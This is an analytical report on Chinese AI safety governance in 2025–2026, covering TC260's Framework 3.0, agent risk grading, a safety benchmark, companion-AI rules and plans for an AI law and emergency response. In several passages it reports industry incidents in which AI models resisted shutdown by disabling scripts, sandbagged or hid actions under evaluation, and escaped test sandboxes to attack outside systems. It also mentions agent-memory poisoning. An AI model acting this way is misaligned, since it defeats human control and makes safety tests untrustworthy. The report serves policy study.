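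TC260 also lists human survival and development among the interests that require timely action, alongside national security and the rights of the public. Its principle on loss of control repeats Xi's 2025 request for monitoring, warning and emergency response and his 2026 phrase about human control. It names the World AI Cooperation Organization, which grew out of Li Qiang's 2025 proposal, for international cooperation. Geopolitechs had expected that organization to replace the China AI Safety and Development Association as the country's main vehicle for AI safety governance.

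#### From a distant danger to a present defect

Framework 1.0 treated uncontrollable AI as a future danger. In version 3.0, TC260 still discusses AI escaping human control as a derivative risk, but it puts much of the behaviour that could lead to this near the top of its list of risks, among the defects of models. A model trying to complete a task may break rules, acquire permissions and outside resources without authorization, and bypass security. It may also deceive evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions.

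A box gives three kinds of incident, which TC260 attributes to reports from the industry:

- Some models kept working after a user told them to stop, by changing or disabling the script that would have shut them down.
- Some noticed that they were in a test and deliberately performed worse, or concealed what they had done, to get a more favourable evaluation.
- Some exploited flaws in a test environment to raise their scores, escaped from it and broke into real outside systems.

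The last kind of behaviour closely resembles the July intrusion by OpenAI's agents, though TC260 names no company or model. The committee concludes that such behaviour threatens both people's ability to operate and interrupt AI and the validity of safety tests. The threat to testing is a problem for China's existing system, in which assessors judge a chatbot by its answers to a bank of questions. If a model can recognize a test, passing is weaker evidence of how it will behave afterwards.

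This is good evidence that TC260's drafters took recent experiments and accidents seriously, but weaker evidence that they believe Chinese models behave this way, because the box doesn't identify where the models came from.

#### Agents, robots and cyberattacks

TC260 also gives agents, embodied AI and AI's effects on cybersecurity their own classes among the risks of using AI.

| Class | Risks | Example |
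|---|---|---|
| Agents | Identity and permissions; reasoning and planning; use of tools; memory | An attacker corrupts an agent's memory, and the agent later makes a wrong decision |
| Embodied AI | Perception; physical action; contact with people; coordination in groups | One faulty machine disrupts a whole automated warehouse |
| Effects on cybersecurity | Spread of attack skills; outdated defences; autonomous attacks | An agent attacks a computer system in order to finish a legitimate task |

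Wen sees the new classes as a structural change. He argues that earlier technology mostly carried information from the physical world into cyberspace, whereas an agent's actions in cyberspace can now affect the physical world.

The most unusual risk in the table is the autonomous attack, because it requires no human attacker. TC260 describes an agent that is given a legitimate task but crosses a boundary, forms the intention to attack and carries out the attack by itself. In serious cases, this could cause a large cybersecurity incident without warning. According to a second box, agents now have access to networks, files and programs, so faulty reasoning can lead directly to real operations when isolation and monitoring are weak. China has had rules against misuse for years, but they do not help much when no person intended harm.

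The committee is more even-handed about open-weight models than it was in 2025. It repeats that users can remove an open model's safeguards and that no one can repair every copy, a criticism that mostly concerns Chinese companies. But it also criticizes closed models, mostly a concern for American companies, because a single company designs their safeguards, outsiders find them hard to inspect and users cannot adjust them. In 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), which carries a longer part of Wen's interview, the interviewer says that the framework also prohibits certain conduct in downloading and using open models. Because the framework is voluntary, this prohibition serves as a warning about what regulators may punish under other rules.

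### Grading an office agent

TC260 first set out principles for grading risks in version 2.0, as SESEC noted. Version 3.0 covers them in a three-page appendix. The main grading criteria remain use, intelligence and scale, and the measures should match the grade. A separate appendix on managing the risks of agents takes up nine of the Chinese text's 48 pages.

*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, states that TC260's framework has a separate tier for advanced systems trained with about 10²⁶ operations. That would resemble California's threshold for frontier models. The claim is doubtful because computing power is not one of the framework's three main criteria, although an assessor could use it as a rough measure of intelligence.

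Suppose that 30 million people use an agent at work. It reads their email, drafts replies, edits shared files and orders office supplies. An assessor could grade it as follows:

1. **Use.** The May guidelines name office work as a lower-risk field, so this criterion points to a low grade.
2. **Intelligence.** The agent plans several steps ahead and acts through other software, which makes it riskier than a chatbot that only answers questions.
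3. **Scale.** With 30 million users, one flaw could expose a great many companies at once.

"Moderate" and "considerable" would both be defensible choices among the five levels that TC260 introduced in 2025. The principle sets no weights, so a company that stresses the setting and a regulator who stresses the scale could reach different grades.

The May guidelines suggest light supervision for this agent. The company would assess itself and report information, and the platform that distributes the agent would enforce its own rules. An official from the China Institute of Cyberspace Studies, which helped draft the framework, described a somewhat stricter arrangement in 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). He wanted to combine companies' self-assessments with third-party checks and spot checks by regulators.

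For the technical measures, the company could use a guide that Xinhuanet, the state news agency's website, published in June 2026 with the think tank CAICT and others. The table matches advice from this guide and the May guidelines to TC260's four agent risks.

| Risk | What could go wrong | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and permissions | The agent opens payroll files that the user never meant to share | Grant only the access that the task needs |
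| Reasoning and planning | Told to "clear my inbox", it deletes signed contracts | Require a person to approve high-risk operations |
| Use of tools | A tampered plug-in sends documents to an outsider | Route tools through a controlled gateway and check suppliers |
| Memory | A false instruction in one document influences later tasks | Separate sessions, encrypt the memory and protect it from changes |

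The June guide has its own five grades, from L1 to L5, which measure how well an agent can defend itself. A high grade is a good sign, the opposite of its meaning in TC260's framework. The guide also recommends connecting agents to an authoritative source of knowledge and names Xinhua's as a suitable one, so the advice is partly self-interested.

If a hospital used the same agent to suggest treatments, its supervision would change even though the model stayed the same. Health regulators could decide whether to allow that use at all and could demand a filing, tests and recalls. This is a sensible way to protect patients, but it fits less well with the incidents in TC260's own box, some of which happened during tests. A model that escapes from a laboratory before its release has no users, so an assessor can learn very little about the danger from its low score for scale.

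### MIIT's benchmark

On 13 July 2026, four days before Xi's speech, a research centre under MIIT began recruiting companies and experts to build a safety benchmark for generative AI. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that the centre considered existing frameworks inadequate for safety governance and believed industry needed a standard testing platform.

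The benchmark will cover content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. Its designers plan to combine human oversight with stress tests and fuzzing, which automatically feeds a model many odd or malformed inputs to find out what makes it fail. They want to reduce invented facts, data leaks and "jailbreaks", which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards.

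The benchmark also covers 31 risks in five categories, as does GB/T 45654, the national standard for chatbots. MIIT's centre therefore probably adopted the standard's list, which leaves out weapons and loss of control. Better jailbreak tests would still help with severe risks, because a criminal who wants help with a weapon has to get past the same safeguards. But none of the benchmark's six dimensions measures whether a model could carry out a cyberattack or would resist a shutdown.

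Sheehan and Singer argued in 2025 that China would need a highly effective evaluation system to advance frontier safety without heavy-handed regulation. After the release of Framework 3.0, Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, told 央广网 that China urgently needed regular professional tests for poisoned training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of models' safeguards. These tests are worthwhile, but testers could run them all without learning how dangerous a model's abilities are.

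### Companions and ethics reviews

The CAC and four other agencies issued final rules on human-like AI services on 10 April 2026, and the rules took effect on 15 July. According to AI Safety in China, the December 2025 draft was intended to cover all human-like AI, but the final rules cover only services that offer "continuous emotional interaction" and exempt tools such as tutoring bots and office assistants.

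| Subject | Draft, December 2025 | Final rules, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A user who may be suicidal | A person must take over the conversation | The provider must take "necessary" steps and contact a guardian or emergency contact |
| Protection of minors | One "minor mode" | Several modes for different ages, with parental consent for users under 14 |
| Virtual partners and relatives | No specific ban for minors | A complete ban for minors |
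| Encouraged uses | Cultural transmission, care of the elderly | Also childcare and support for people with special needs |

The newsletter had predicted that the agencies would drop the requirement for a person to take over every dangerous conversation, which would have been difficult for a service with millions of users. The agencies therefore made the rules easier for industry overall but stricter for children.

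TC260 warned about emotional dependence in Framework 2.0, three months before the CAC published the draft. A concern in the voluntary framework can quickly become law when the harm is familiar and the CAC already regulates the companies. The timing does not prove that the framework caused the rules, since both came from bodies under the same regulator. TC260 had warned about uncontrollable AI a year before Framework 2.0, but no comparable rule had followed by the time it published version 3.0.

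On 2 April MIIT and nine other institutions finalized less conspicuous rules that may matter more to frontier laboratories. The rules require universities, research institutes and companies to set up AI ethics committees, which must review projects before work proceeds. Certain high-risk projects also need a second review by experts. The draft had required a committee only "where conditions permit", but the final rules omit that qualification.

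### Broad or frontier-focused?

None of the year's documents has a trigger that applies only to the most capable models.

| Document | Trigger | Main risks | Binding on companies? | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics review rules (April) | AI research and development projects | Research ethics | Yes | Broad |
| Companion rules (April) | Continuous emotional interaction | Dependence, self-harm, harm to minors | Yes | Broad |
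| Agent guidelines (May) | Use of an agent, with more supervision in sensitive sectors | Excess permissions, privacy, fraud, cyberattacks | No | Broad |
| MIIT's benchmark (begun in July) | Evaluation of generative AI | Content, bias, privacy, jailbreaks | No | Broad |
| Framework 3.0 (September) | Setting, intelligence and scale together | Everyday harms, loss of control, catastrophic risks | No | Broad, with much frontier content |

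Framework 3.0 is the hardest to classify. Its boxes cover behaviour that researchers have observed mainly in advanced models, and its call for principles on catastrophic risk would make little sense for a shopping assistant. But it lists these concerns in a general catalogue alongside biased data and badly kept records, so a regulator could adopt the parts on everyday harms and leave out the rest.

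The focus on agents makes the distinction less sharp than it was for chatbots. Testing for forbidden political answers does not help contain a model that tries to escape, but narrow permissions, reliable logs and a working off switch protect against both an office assistant's mistakes and a very capable system pursuing the wrong goal. If regulators required these controls for ordinary agents, they would gain some protection against severe risks without writing a separate rule for frontier models. The protection would be incomplete because more capable models are better at finding flaws in their controls.

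The ethics rules could fill another part of the gap, since they apply before a company offers anything to the public. The 2023 measures do not cover models meant only for internal use. An ethics committee could question the training of such a model, but it would usually be the laboratory's own committee or a service centre the laboratory had hired. Two state-linked institutes plan to write standards on how reviewers should assess risks and what technical skills they need. Those standards will largely determine whether a committee looks for dangerous abilities or mainly checks consent forms and bias.

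## September to November 2026: state security's demands and plans for an AI law

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on the risks of AI on 13 September 2026, the day before TC260 released the third version of its safety framework. His ministry handles foreign intelligence and counter-espionage. He called for stronger security reviews, a platform to supervise AI and specific laws. Seven weeks later, an NDRC official promised faster work on a basic, comprehensive AI law, which the State Council had included in its 2023 and 2024 legislative plans and then dropped. By early December, neither the ministry's demands nor the NDRC's promise had led to a new duty for developers of the most capable models.

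### Six kinds of risk

Chen's essay appeared in *China Cyberspace* (中国网信), a magazine that the CAC manages. According to Caixin, he opened with an instruction from Xi to improve the system for supervising AI and to keep the initiative in developing and governing it. He also cited the holistic national security concept. 金融界's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026) reprints his account of the risks.

| Field | What Chen described | Where the harm mainly comes from |
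|---|---|---|
| Politics | Deepfakes, AI-written text and bot accounts that spread rumours and hostility cheaply | "Hostile forces" |
| Cybersecurity | Models that find software flaws and carry out complex attacks | Some states and organizations |
| Secrets | Data mining and profiling by spies, leaks through foreign AI products | Foreign intelligence agencies, careless Chinese users |
| Technology | Trade blacklists, monopolized standards, closed-source ecosystems | Countries that lead in AI |
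| Society | Opaque algorithms, poisoned data, unclear liability, laws that lag behind | AI systems and the people who run them |
| War | AI that helps armies gather intelligence, choose targets and make decisions | Armed forces |

Chen put politics first, as the doctrine requires, writing that more than 500 million people in China were using AI products by June 2026 and that enemies could use the same technology to wage "cognitive warfare" against the political system.

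Only the second risk depends on how capable the newest models are. Chen named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a new stage in which attack and defence are fully automatic and AI fights AI. He said some states and organizations can already find flaws in bulk, link them into a path of attack and complete complex hacking tasks. An attacker who once needed a skilled team to get into a power company's network might now need only access to such a model. Chen considered this a serious danger to China's critical information infrastructure, the computer systems behind services such as energy, transport and finance. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), written for foreign readers, includes this warning but omits the models' names.

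His third risk also involved recent technology. He said open-source agents such as OpenClaw, which he called by its Chinese nickname, the "lobster", had structural problems that could let outsiders take remote control of a user's device. But here he was more worried about stolen secrets than about what an agent might do by itself.

The list does not include loss of control. Twelve days earlier, Wang Lihong, a deputy director of the CAC's cybersecurity coordination bureau, had listed five risks at a press conference, the second of which included "extreme" loss of control (央视新闻, *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战*, 2026). Wang cited recent cases in which frontier models under safety evaluation got around their sandboxes and attacked real outside systems, and called for a high degree of vigilance.

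The two officials' lists came out through the CAC within a fortnight. The officials agreed about cyberattacks and foreign technology controls, but differed over whether a model could be dangerous without an enemy behind it. Their jobs probably explain part of the difference, since a counter-espionage ministry looks for hostile people and a runaway model need not involve any. Their disagreement is a reason not to treat Chen's list as the government's settled view.

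The fifth risk Wang Lihong listed, "technological hegemony", included a complaint that certain countries fabricate test reports on large models to smear other countries' technology. Wang named no such report, but the complaint could make cooperation on testing harder, because an official who believes it could use it to dismiss any foreign laboratory's finding that a Chinese model is unsafe.

### What Chen asked for

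China Daily reports these demands:

- closer coordination between departments and stronger security reviews
- an AI security supervision platform to monitor risks and give early warning
- more research on major questions, such as where AI is heading
- more research on basic principles, chips and software
- faster progress on specific laws covering AI research, development, application and oversight

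None of them applies only to highly capable models. The security reviews are best suited to countering espionage. China's existing cybersecurity reviews examine what operators of critical infrastructure buy and how large online platforms handle data, so a stricter version could keep a foreign chatbot out of a power company or stop sensitive data from leaving the country. Reviewing every powerful model before release would be a much larger step, and China Daily's account contains nothing that specific.

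The platform could help people defend against advanced models by collecting reports of automated break-ins, or it could serve political control by tracking deepfakes and bot accounts. Chen's ordering of the risks suggests that political content would be a high priority, though the account doesn't name an agency to run the platform or specify any data that companies would have to supply.

Research on where AI is heading is closer to frontier oversight, because a government that wants warning of dangerous abilities has to follow what the newest models can do. Chen's request for laws on research and development could matter even more, because such laws could cover models that a laboratory keeps to itself, which the 2023 measures do not. But he may equally have meant rules on data theft from laboratories or support for Chinese chips.

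Chen's remedies also do not match his most concrete fear. A Chinese review or platform cannot restrain an American company's model that an attacker runs abroad; it can only help China notice attacks and repair its systems. Someone persuaded by Chen's second risk might reasonably conclude that China needs an equally capable model of its own to find the flaws first, and his request for research on chips and software fits that conclusion.

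Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026), a Bloomberg report, calls the essay one of Beijing's most detailed warnings about AI. According to the report, Chen sees the risks mainly as matters of political control, technological sovereignty, foreign threats and rivalry between states. The Chinese text supports this reading, since only the fifth risk is chiefly about AI going wrong in ordinary use. The essay shows that the security ministry had noticed what frontier models could do, but it is weaker evidence that the ministry wanted to supervise the laboratories that build them in China.

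### The American calls to slow down

Chen's essay came out one day after Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in a blog post that AI's abilities were outpacing its safeguards. Amodei proposed coordination between companies, the United States and other democracies. OpenAI had also called for slower development of frontier AI. Chen did not mention the American calls, and Bloomberg found no sign that he had timed his essay as a reply.

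Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, reported that Beijing had dismissed US calls to slow AI development. The essay calls for more security and more technology but does not address the speed of development, so that refusal should not be read into it.

A refusal fits what Xi had said in July. In his Shanghai speech he compared AI to a *qianlima* (千里马), a legendary horse that can cover a thousand *li* in a day, and wanted it to run both fast and steadily. Xinhua explained two days later that making AI trustworthy did not mean putting it in shackles. On this view, safety allows AI to develop quickly, so officials need not choose between the two. The American proposal rests on the opposite belief, that at some point fast development leaves too little time for safeguards.

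Chinese officials also had reasons to distrust the offer itself. Amodei proposed coordination among democracies, so China would have had no part in setting the terms. Chinese laboratories could catch up if only American ones slowed down, but if everyone did, China's disadvantage in chips and models might become permanent. Xi had objected in July to countries that stretch the concept of national security in AI and put their own security above that of others. In an essay calling for more security reviews at home, Chen made a similar complaint about technology controls imposed in the name of national security.

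None of this ruled out talks with the United States. On 24 October a Caixin headline reported that the foreign minister, Wang Yi, had told American visitors that the two countries were able, and had a responsibility, to develop and control AI together. "Control" (管控) could cover agreements on particular dangers, but nothing in the Chinese statements of that autumn suggests that Beijing wanted an agreement on the pace of AI development.

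### The law that left the plan

A general AI law had seemed closer in 2023, when the State Council's legislative plan listed a draft among the bills it was preparing to send to the NPC's Standing Committee. The State Council listed the draft again in its plan for 2024, two months before the Third Plenum asked for an AI safety supervision system. Listing a bill means that officials are working on it, but neither plan led to a submission.

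The State Council dropped the bill from its legislative plan for 2025 without giving a reason. It promised instead to advance legislative work on the "healthy development" of AI, which could mean one law, several laws or amendments to existing ones. It published the plan in May 2025, within weeks of Xi's call to the Politburo for faster rules and in the same month as a white paper that promised faster AI legislation. This timing weakens the case that Party directives were driving a general law forward, because the State Council removed the one concrete project just as the leaders' language grew stronger.

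Legal scholars had meanwhile written their own drafts. Yang, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues' *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* (2024) is a collection of short papers on whether China needed an AI law and could write one, published in the social sciences journal of Beihang University in Beijing. The editors thought two recent proposals, a scholars' draft of an AI law and the second version of a model law, had helped make support for legislation the mainstream view among academics, but they also found considerable disagreement about the law's aims, structure and specific rules. The contributors included Zhang Linghan and Zhou Hui, who had led the work on the two proposals, and a researcher from the state-linked think tank CAICT.

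The model law would require a permit for AI products on a government "negative list" and only registration for the rest. Officials could put frontier models on the list or limit it to uses such as medical diagnosis, so it could fit either frontier-focused or broad oversight. Caixin reported that scholars at Zhejiang University added another draft in October 2026. These texts have no official standing, but the eventual drafters can borrow clauses from them, and ministries can learn which proposals companies will oppose.

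### One law or many rules

Legal scholars Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and Dai Xin of Peking University defended the gradual approach in a *Legal Daily* interview, excerpted in China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026). They want China to regulate particular sectors first and pass a comprehensive law once conditions are right. They argue that a hospital and a video app carry very different risks, and that a single law for both would tend to be too general to guide either. In the meantime, court cases, local laws and pilot schemes can show which rules work.

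They also think that legislators should now focus on removing barriers to AI's development and filling legal gaps on data, intellectual property and liability. This is a policy preference as well as a view about how to legislate. A government that wants AI in every industry has less reason to rush a law that might slow adoption.

In *以网络安全法治护航人工智能健康发展*, Zou Xuegeng (2026), who teaches law at the China University of Political Science and Law, illustrated the gradual approach with an opinion on AI disputes that the Supreme People's Court issued on 7 September 2026. Under the opinion, courts should normally hold someone liable for harm from AI only if that person was at fault, unless a law provides otherwise. Judges should consider how people were using the system, how autonomous it was and how transparent its technology was.

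If a chatbot invents a crime and attributes it to a real person, the victim can notify the company that provides the chatbot under the court's opinion. The company becomes liable for the damage if it does not promptly take necessary measures, such as stopping the model from generating the claim. The court also barred creating and publishing a recognizable digital double of someone without that person's consent. Judges can apply these rules without waiting for an AI law. Zou expects the meaning of "autonomy" and "transparency" to become clear only as cases accumulate, and regards rulemaking as a process without an end point.

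That is a good way to learn about cloned voices, which produce many disputes with limited damage in each. It works badly for rare and severe accidents, because finding the right rule for escaped models this way would take a series of escapes. Liability also begins after the harm. It gives a laboratory a reason to be careful, but it does not require the laboratory to test a model before training is finished, or give an inspector the right to inspect it.

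Part of the case for a single law is that it would give regulators firmer legal authority. Zhi and Dai themselves want China eventually to move algorithm registration, transparency and security assessment into higher-level legislation, so that these duties carry more weight and are easier to enforce. Ministries also need a legal basis for new obligations, and the AI article in the Cybersecurity Law is very general. A comprehensive law could give regulators clear power over models that the public does not use. It could also name the lead agency, which the Central Committee, the State Council and the legislature have all left undecided since 2024.

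A single law would not necessarily do any of this for frontier AI. Zhi and Dai's priorities for the next three to five years are to supply data and computing power, strengthen registration and assessment, clarify responsibilities, and connect with international governance. They mention safety "red lines" without saying what these should forbid. A comprehensive law built on that list could still have no threshold for the most capable models.

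### The promise of 3 November

At a news conference on 3 November, Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director of the NDRC's department for innovation and high technology, said the government would draw on its experience of governing AI to speed up "basic, comprehensive" AI legislation (基础性综合性立法), according to Caixin. It would also speed up separate laws on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses, and set safety standards and ethical rules for AI's whole life cycle.

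So the NDRC did not choose between the two camps. A short general law could set the principles and the division of powers, and other laws and rules could add the detail, much as they now do for cybersecurity. Scholars who want sector rules first would still get them, but after the general law.

The words "basic" and "comprehensive" are new. They describe a general AI law, which the official promises of 2025 and early 2026 did not. Xi had asked for faster AI legislation as early as 2019, so the promise of speed is not new. Wang Ruomeng gave no date for a draft. Because the NDRC coordinates AI Plus, its preferred law would probably give a good deal of space to promoting AI.

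Caixin noted the day after the news conference that China still had no national law devoted to AI. There was no public sign of an official draft by early December. At the legislature's usual pace, even a bill submitted that month would probably not become law before mid-2027, and it could take until early 2028.

### The leadership's autumn meetings

The new promise did not follow from a plenum on AI. The Central Committee's Fifth Plenum, held from 26 to 29 October 2026, adopted a resolution on the Party's discipline and self-governance. In Xinhua's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026), the review of the Politburo's work over the past year covers subjects from the economy and culture to the armed forces and Taiwan but has no separate item on AI. A Politburo meeting that *People's Daily* reported on 24 October dealt with inspections of central Party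 and state bodies.

The Politburo had last mentioned AI in a published economic agenda on 30 July, when it set priorities for the second half of the year. Harbin's city broadcaster reported that it asked officials to carry AI Plus further, develop the "intelligent economy" and improve the system for governing AI. As usual, adoption came before governance. The Politburo did not call for a law, but the NDRC can cite the general request to improve governance to justify discussing one.

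On 1 December the Party newspaper *People's Daily* published an essay on building a "safe and controllable" system for developing AI. The essay called safety and control an increasingly important condition for high-quality development, and still relied on Xi's July speech in Shanghai for its authority.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

On 6 November the NPC's Standing Committee ratified the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Li Qiang had proposed in 2025. Representatives of 29 founding members had signed the agreement on 16 July 2026, the day before Xi's speech. 央视网's *天天学习丨中南海月刊（2026.07）* (2026) describes the new body as the first intergovernmental organization for AI.

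Ratification commits China as a state. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), the official account of the session, mentions no duty for Chinese companies and no change to domestic AI rules. An agreement to found an organization ordinarily covers membership, funding and decision-making, so it would affect Chinese developers only if legislators or regulators later turned the organization's work into domestic rules.

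At the July conference, China mostly offered other countries help in using AI. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, centres for AI applications with regional groups such as the African Union and ASEAN, and the use of a Chinese weather-warning system in 30 countries. The chair's statement also called for graded management of risks and faster work on safety standards, according to Xinhua. If the new organization takes up this work, its members might one day agree on common tests for dangerous models. China can now propose such tests there, but they would cover the models that worried Chen only if the United States and its companies took part.

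The legislators made other decisions that day that bear on AI within China. They removed Li Lecheng as minister of industry and information technology, and Xinhua gave no reason. In March, his ministry had emphasized keeping AI under human control more than any other ministry had. The legislators also amended fifteen laws, including the Emergency Response Law.

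## Monitoring, early warning and emergency response since 2025

In April 2025 Xi Jinping asked for AI monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The request had reappeared in four national documents by 6 November 2026, when the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress changed one phrase in the Emergency Response Law. That change was unrelated to AI. Parts of China's large emergency response system would work for an AI incident, but officials built nearly all of it for floods, epidemics, industrial accidents and cyberattacks, and they have added little for AI.

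### The phrase from 2021 to 2026

The table starts with the two precedents that Wagner and Zhou named in DigiChina's *Xi’s Message to the Politburo on AI*.

| Date | Document | Issued by | Wording on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | Ethical norms | An expert committee of the science ministry | Mechanisms similar to those Xi later asked for |
| February 2025 | National emergency plan | Central Committee and State Council | "AI safety" as one of many things to monitor |
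| April 2025 | Readout of the Politburo session | Xi, through Xinhua | Technology monitoring, risk warning, emergency response |
| August 2025 | AI Plus opinions | State Council | The same |
| March 2026 | Outline of the five-year plan | State Council, approved by the NPC | *Safety* monitoring, risk early warning, emergency response |
| September 2026 | Framework 3.0, principle 1.5 | TC260 | *Laws and regulations*, technology monitoring, risk warning, emergency response |
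| 9 October 2026 | Opinions on "new quality productive forces" | Central Committee and State Council | The same as in April 2025 |

The drafters probably treat "technology monitoring" and "safety monitoring" as interchangeable, since the Outline changed the term to "safety monitoring", in AI Safety China's translation, but "technology monitoring" was back by September. The terms could differ in meaning, because monitoring a technology can mean following how capable it is becoming, while safety monitoring suggests watching for harm.

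TC260 put laws and regulations at the head of the list and replaced Xi's call for AI to be "safe, reliable, and controllable" with a statement that AI should always remain under human control. Under the same principle, it listed agents whose behaviour gets out of control as a prominent risk. This version is the closest to the concerns of frontier safety researchers, but the framework is voluntary.

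In October the Central Committee and the State Council used Xi's wording again in a document on "new quality productive forces", his term for growth driven by new technology. The request is the last sentence of the item on AI Plus, after passages on AI phones, humanoid robots, computing power and test bases for industry. Five items later, in a paragraph on market regulation, the document calls for stronger governance of AI and biology and for joint supervision by several departments. It also calls for fewer on-site inspections, which may be unwelcome to those who want inspectors in AI laboratories.

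The phrase had gained authority since August 2025, because a joint document of the Central Committee and the State Council outranks a cabinet policy, but its content had hardly changed. Eighteen months after the Politburo session, officials were still told to *build* (构建) the three systems rather than improve them. Drafters reuse stock phrases, so the verb doesn't prove that none of the systems existed, but it is consistent with the available evidence about them.

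### Who watches, and with what data

The February 2025 plan gives the clearest instruction to monitor AI. The Central Committee and the State Council issued it to replace a general plan from 2005, and Zhengzhou Daily (2025) printed the text. It requires local authorities and government departments to improve their monitoring networks, share what they collect and look for early signs of an emergency. The list of things to watch includes rainfall, earthquakes, crowds, crop pests, unusual financial movements and network data security, and ends with AI safety.

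Monitoring systems already exist for most items on the plan's list. Weather stations measure rain, for example, and hospitals report infections. The plan mentions AI safety only in this list, and it does not say which agency should monitor it, what that agency should measure or which companies should send it data.

The state mostly receives paperwork from before a launch. The CAC gets filings on algorithms and public chatbots, with self-assessments and test results. These record how a company described its service on one date, so they would not show that an agent had just begun using a stolen password or that an update had made a model much better at hacking.

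The companies hold the live information about users' requests, the tools an agent called and the files it opened. TC260's emergency response guide for generative AI services, issued in September 2025, makes "monitoring and early warning" one of four phases of a provider's work, according to Digital Policy Alert. A provider that followed the guide would monitor its own service, but the regulator would still depend on the provider to report what it saw.

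Models under development are harder to monitor because a laboratory has nothing to file until it launches something. Yet some of the most worrying behaviour has occurred before release. Besides the escapes from test environments, TC260 mentions in Framework 3.0 that advanced models have autonomously carried out simulated multi-step cyberattacks during research and testing.

TC260 took such cases from research, testing and industry reports. That is a reasonable way to write a framework, but as a way to monitor incidents it is biased toward those that companies choose to publish. A Chinese laboratory that did not disclose an escape would look safer than an American one that did.

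Chen Yixin's proposed supervision platform might fill part of this gap, but only if companies had to supply it with data, including data on unreleased models.

### Who may raise the alarm

China's general alert system has four colour-coded levels, rising from blue through yellow and orange to red. The level depends on how urgent the danger is, how it is developing and how much harm it might do. Governments at county level and above issue the alerts or authorize a department or emergency command to do so. The State Council, or a department it chooses, sets the threshold for each colour.

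The plan provides for alerts about foreseeable natural disasters, accidents and public health emergencies. Each alert must give the type of danger, its level, its starting time, the area it may affect and what people should do. Officials may beat gongs, blow whistles or knock on doors to reach remote villages and people without phones.

This works well for a typhoon but poorly for a model that runs on servers in one province and serves customers in all the others. A county government that can warn people about its own river has no means of discovering that an AI company's new agent has learned to get around its permissions. "The area it may affect" would often be the whole country, or could not be tied to any particular place.

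The plan also sets no threshold for AI, and neither does Xi's request, which the later documents repeat. A regulator could set simple thresholds, such as a red alert when a model is copying itself between companies' servers and an orange alert when criminals in several provinces start using the same hacking agent. Without such a rule, an official who suspects trouble has to weigh the career risk of raising a false alarm against that of raising one too late.

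After an alert, authorities may evacuate people, close areas and, where necessary and lawful, suspend work, production and operations. A broad reading of these powers could include switching off a dangerous AI service, though the company would surely question the legal basis.

AI-related warnings have so far been simpler. Cybersecurity authorities published several about the agent OpenClaw in early 2026, after it had become popular. Such warnings are useful to people who have installed a risky product, but they would come too late to help against the autonomous attacks that TC260 describes in Framework 3.0.

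### An emergency without a category

The National People's Congress revised the Emergency Response Law in June 2024, three weeks before the Third Plenum. The law covers sudden events that cause or may cause serious harm to society, and sorts them into natural disasters, accidents, public health emergencies and social safety incidents. The first three are graded as ordinary, relatively major, major or especially major. The February 2025 plan uses the same scheme and has no category for AI, so officials would have to classify an AI incident by the harm it did.

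| Incident | Likely category | Who coordinates under the plan |
|---|---|---|
| An agent breaks into a power company's network | Accident (cybersecurity) | CAC |
| A model helps someone make a pathogen, and people fall ill | Public health emergency, or a social safety incident if it is terrorism | National Health Commission, Ministry of Public Security |
| AI-written rumours set off unrest | Social safety incident | Ministry of Public Security |
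| A model copies itself to outside servers but does no visible damage | Unclear | Unclear, perhaps the CAC |

There are good reasons for this approach. Doctors treat a disease the same way whether or not a chatbot helped create it, and engineers restore a power network the same way after any attack. A separate command structure for AI emergencies could hinder their work.

The plan does not assign anyone the tasks that arise only because AI was involved: identifying the responsible model, stopping every copy that can be stopped, preserving the logs and checking whether other companies' models behave the same way. In the case in the last row of the table, there may be no other emergency to respond to, and the response might not begin until someone decides that serious harm is likely.

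Two provisions would help in an extreme case. Officials must immediately report any event that might grow into a major one, whatever its current grade. They should also raise the response level decisively for extreme events that are improbable, high-risk and out of the ordinary. A runaway model would fit that description better than most events would, although the provision was not written about AI.

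County authorities normally command the response to ordinary incidents, cities to relatively major ones, and provinces to the two highest grades. The central authorities step in when a province cannot cope, and they can set up a new national command if no existing one is suitable. After an especially major emergency, investigators sent or authorized by the State Council must establish the causes and publish their findings as the rules require. Applied to AI, this requirement would give China an official public account of a serious failure, which it now lacks, but only for emergencies of the highest grade.

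#### The guide for chatbot companies

TC260's emergency response guide is specifically for AI incidents. The committee released a draft on 18 December 2024 for two weeks of public comment (Digital Policy Alert, *Opened consultation on TC260 guide*, 2024). This was four months before the Politburo session, so the guide cannot have originated in Xi's request.

The final version sorts incidents into ten categories, including prohibited content, data leaks and cyberattacks, according to MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025). Severity depends partly on how important the affected service and its data are, and on how much business is lost. The guide covers preparation, monitoring, response and a review afterwards. TC260 wants providers to write plans for different kinds and grades of incident, train their staff and set up a response team.

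These steps are sensible and would probably help a chatbot company recover faster from a leak. But the guide is voluntary, and TC260 wrote it to support the 2023 measures on generative AI, which don't cover models that a laboratory keeps for internal use. Business losses are also a poor measure of how serious an escape from a test environment is, because the laboratory may not lose any money.

*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) cites the guide as one sign of a broad consensus that China should prepare for such risks. Another is a September 2024 statement in which Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and other experts asked governments to create institutions for AI "emergency preparedness". Both documents support preparation, but they agree much less about what to prepare for. The experts had catastrophes in mind, while the guide's best-known categories are the ordinary problems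 of an online service.

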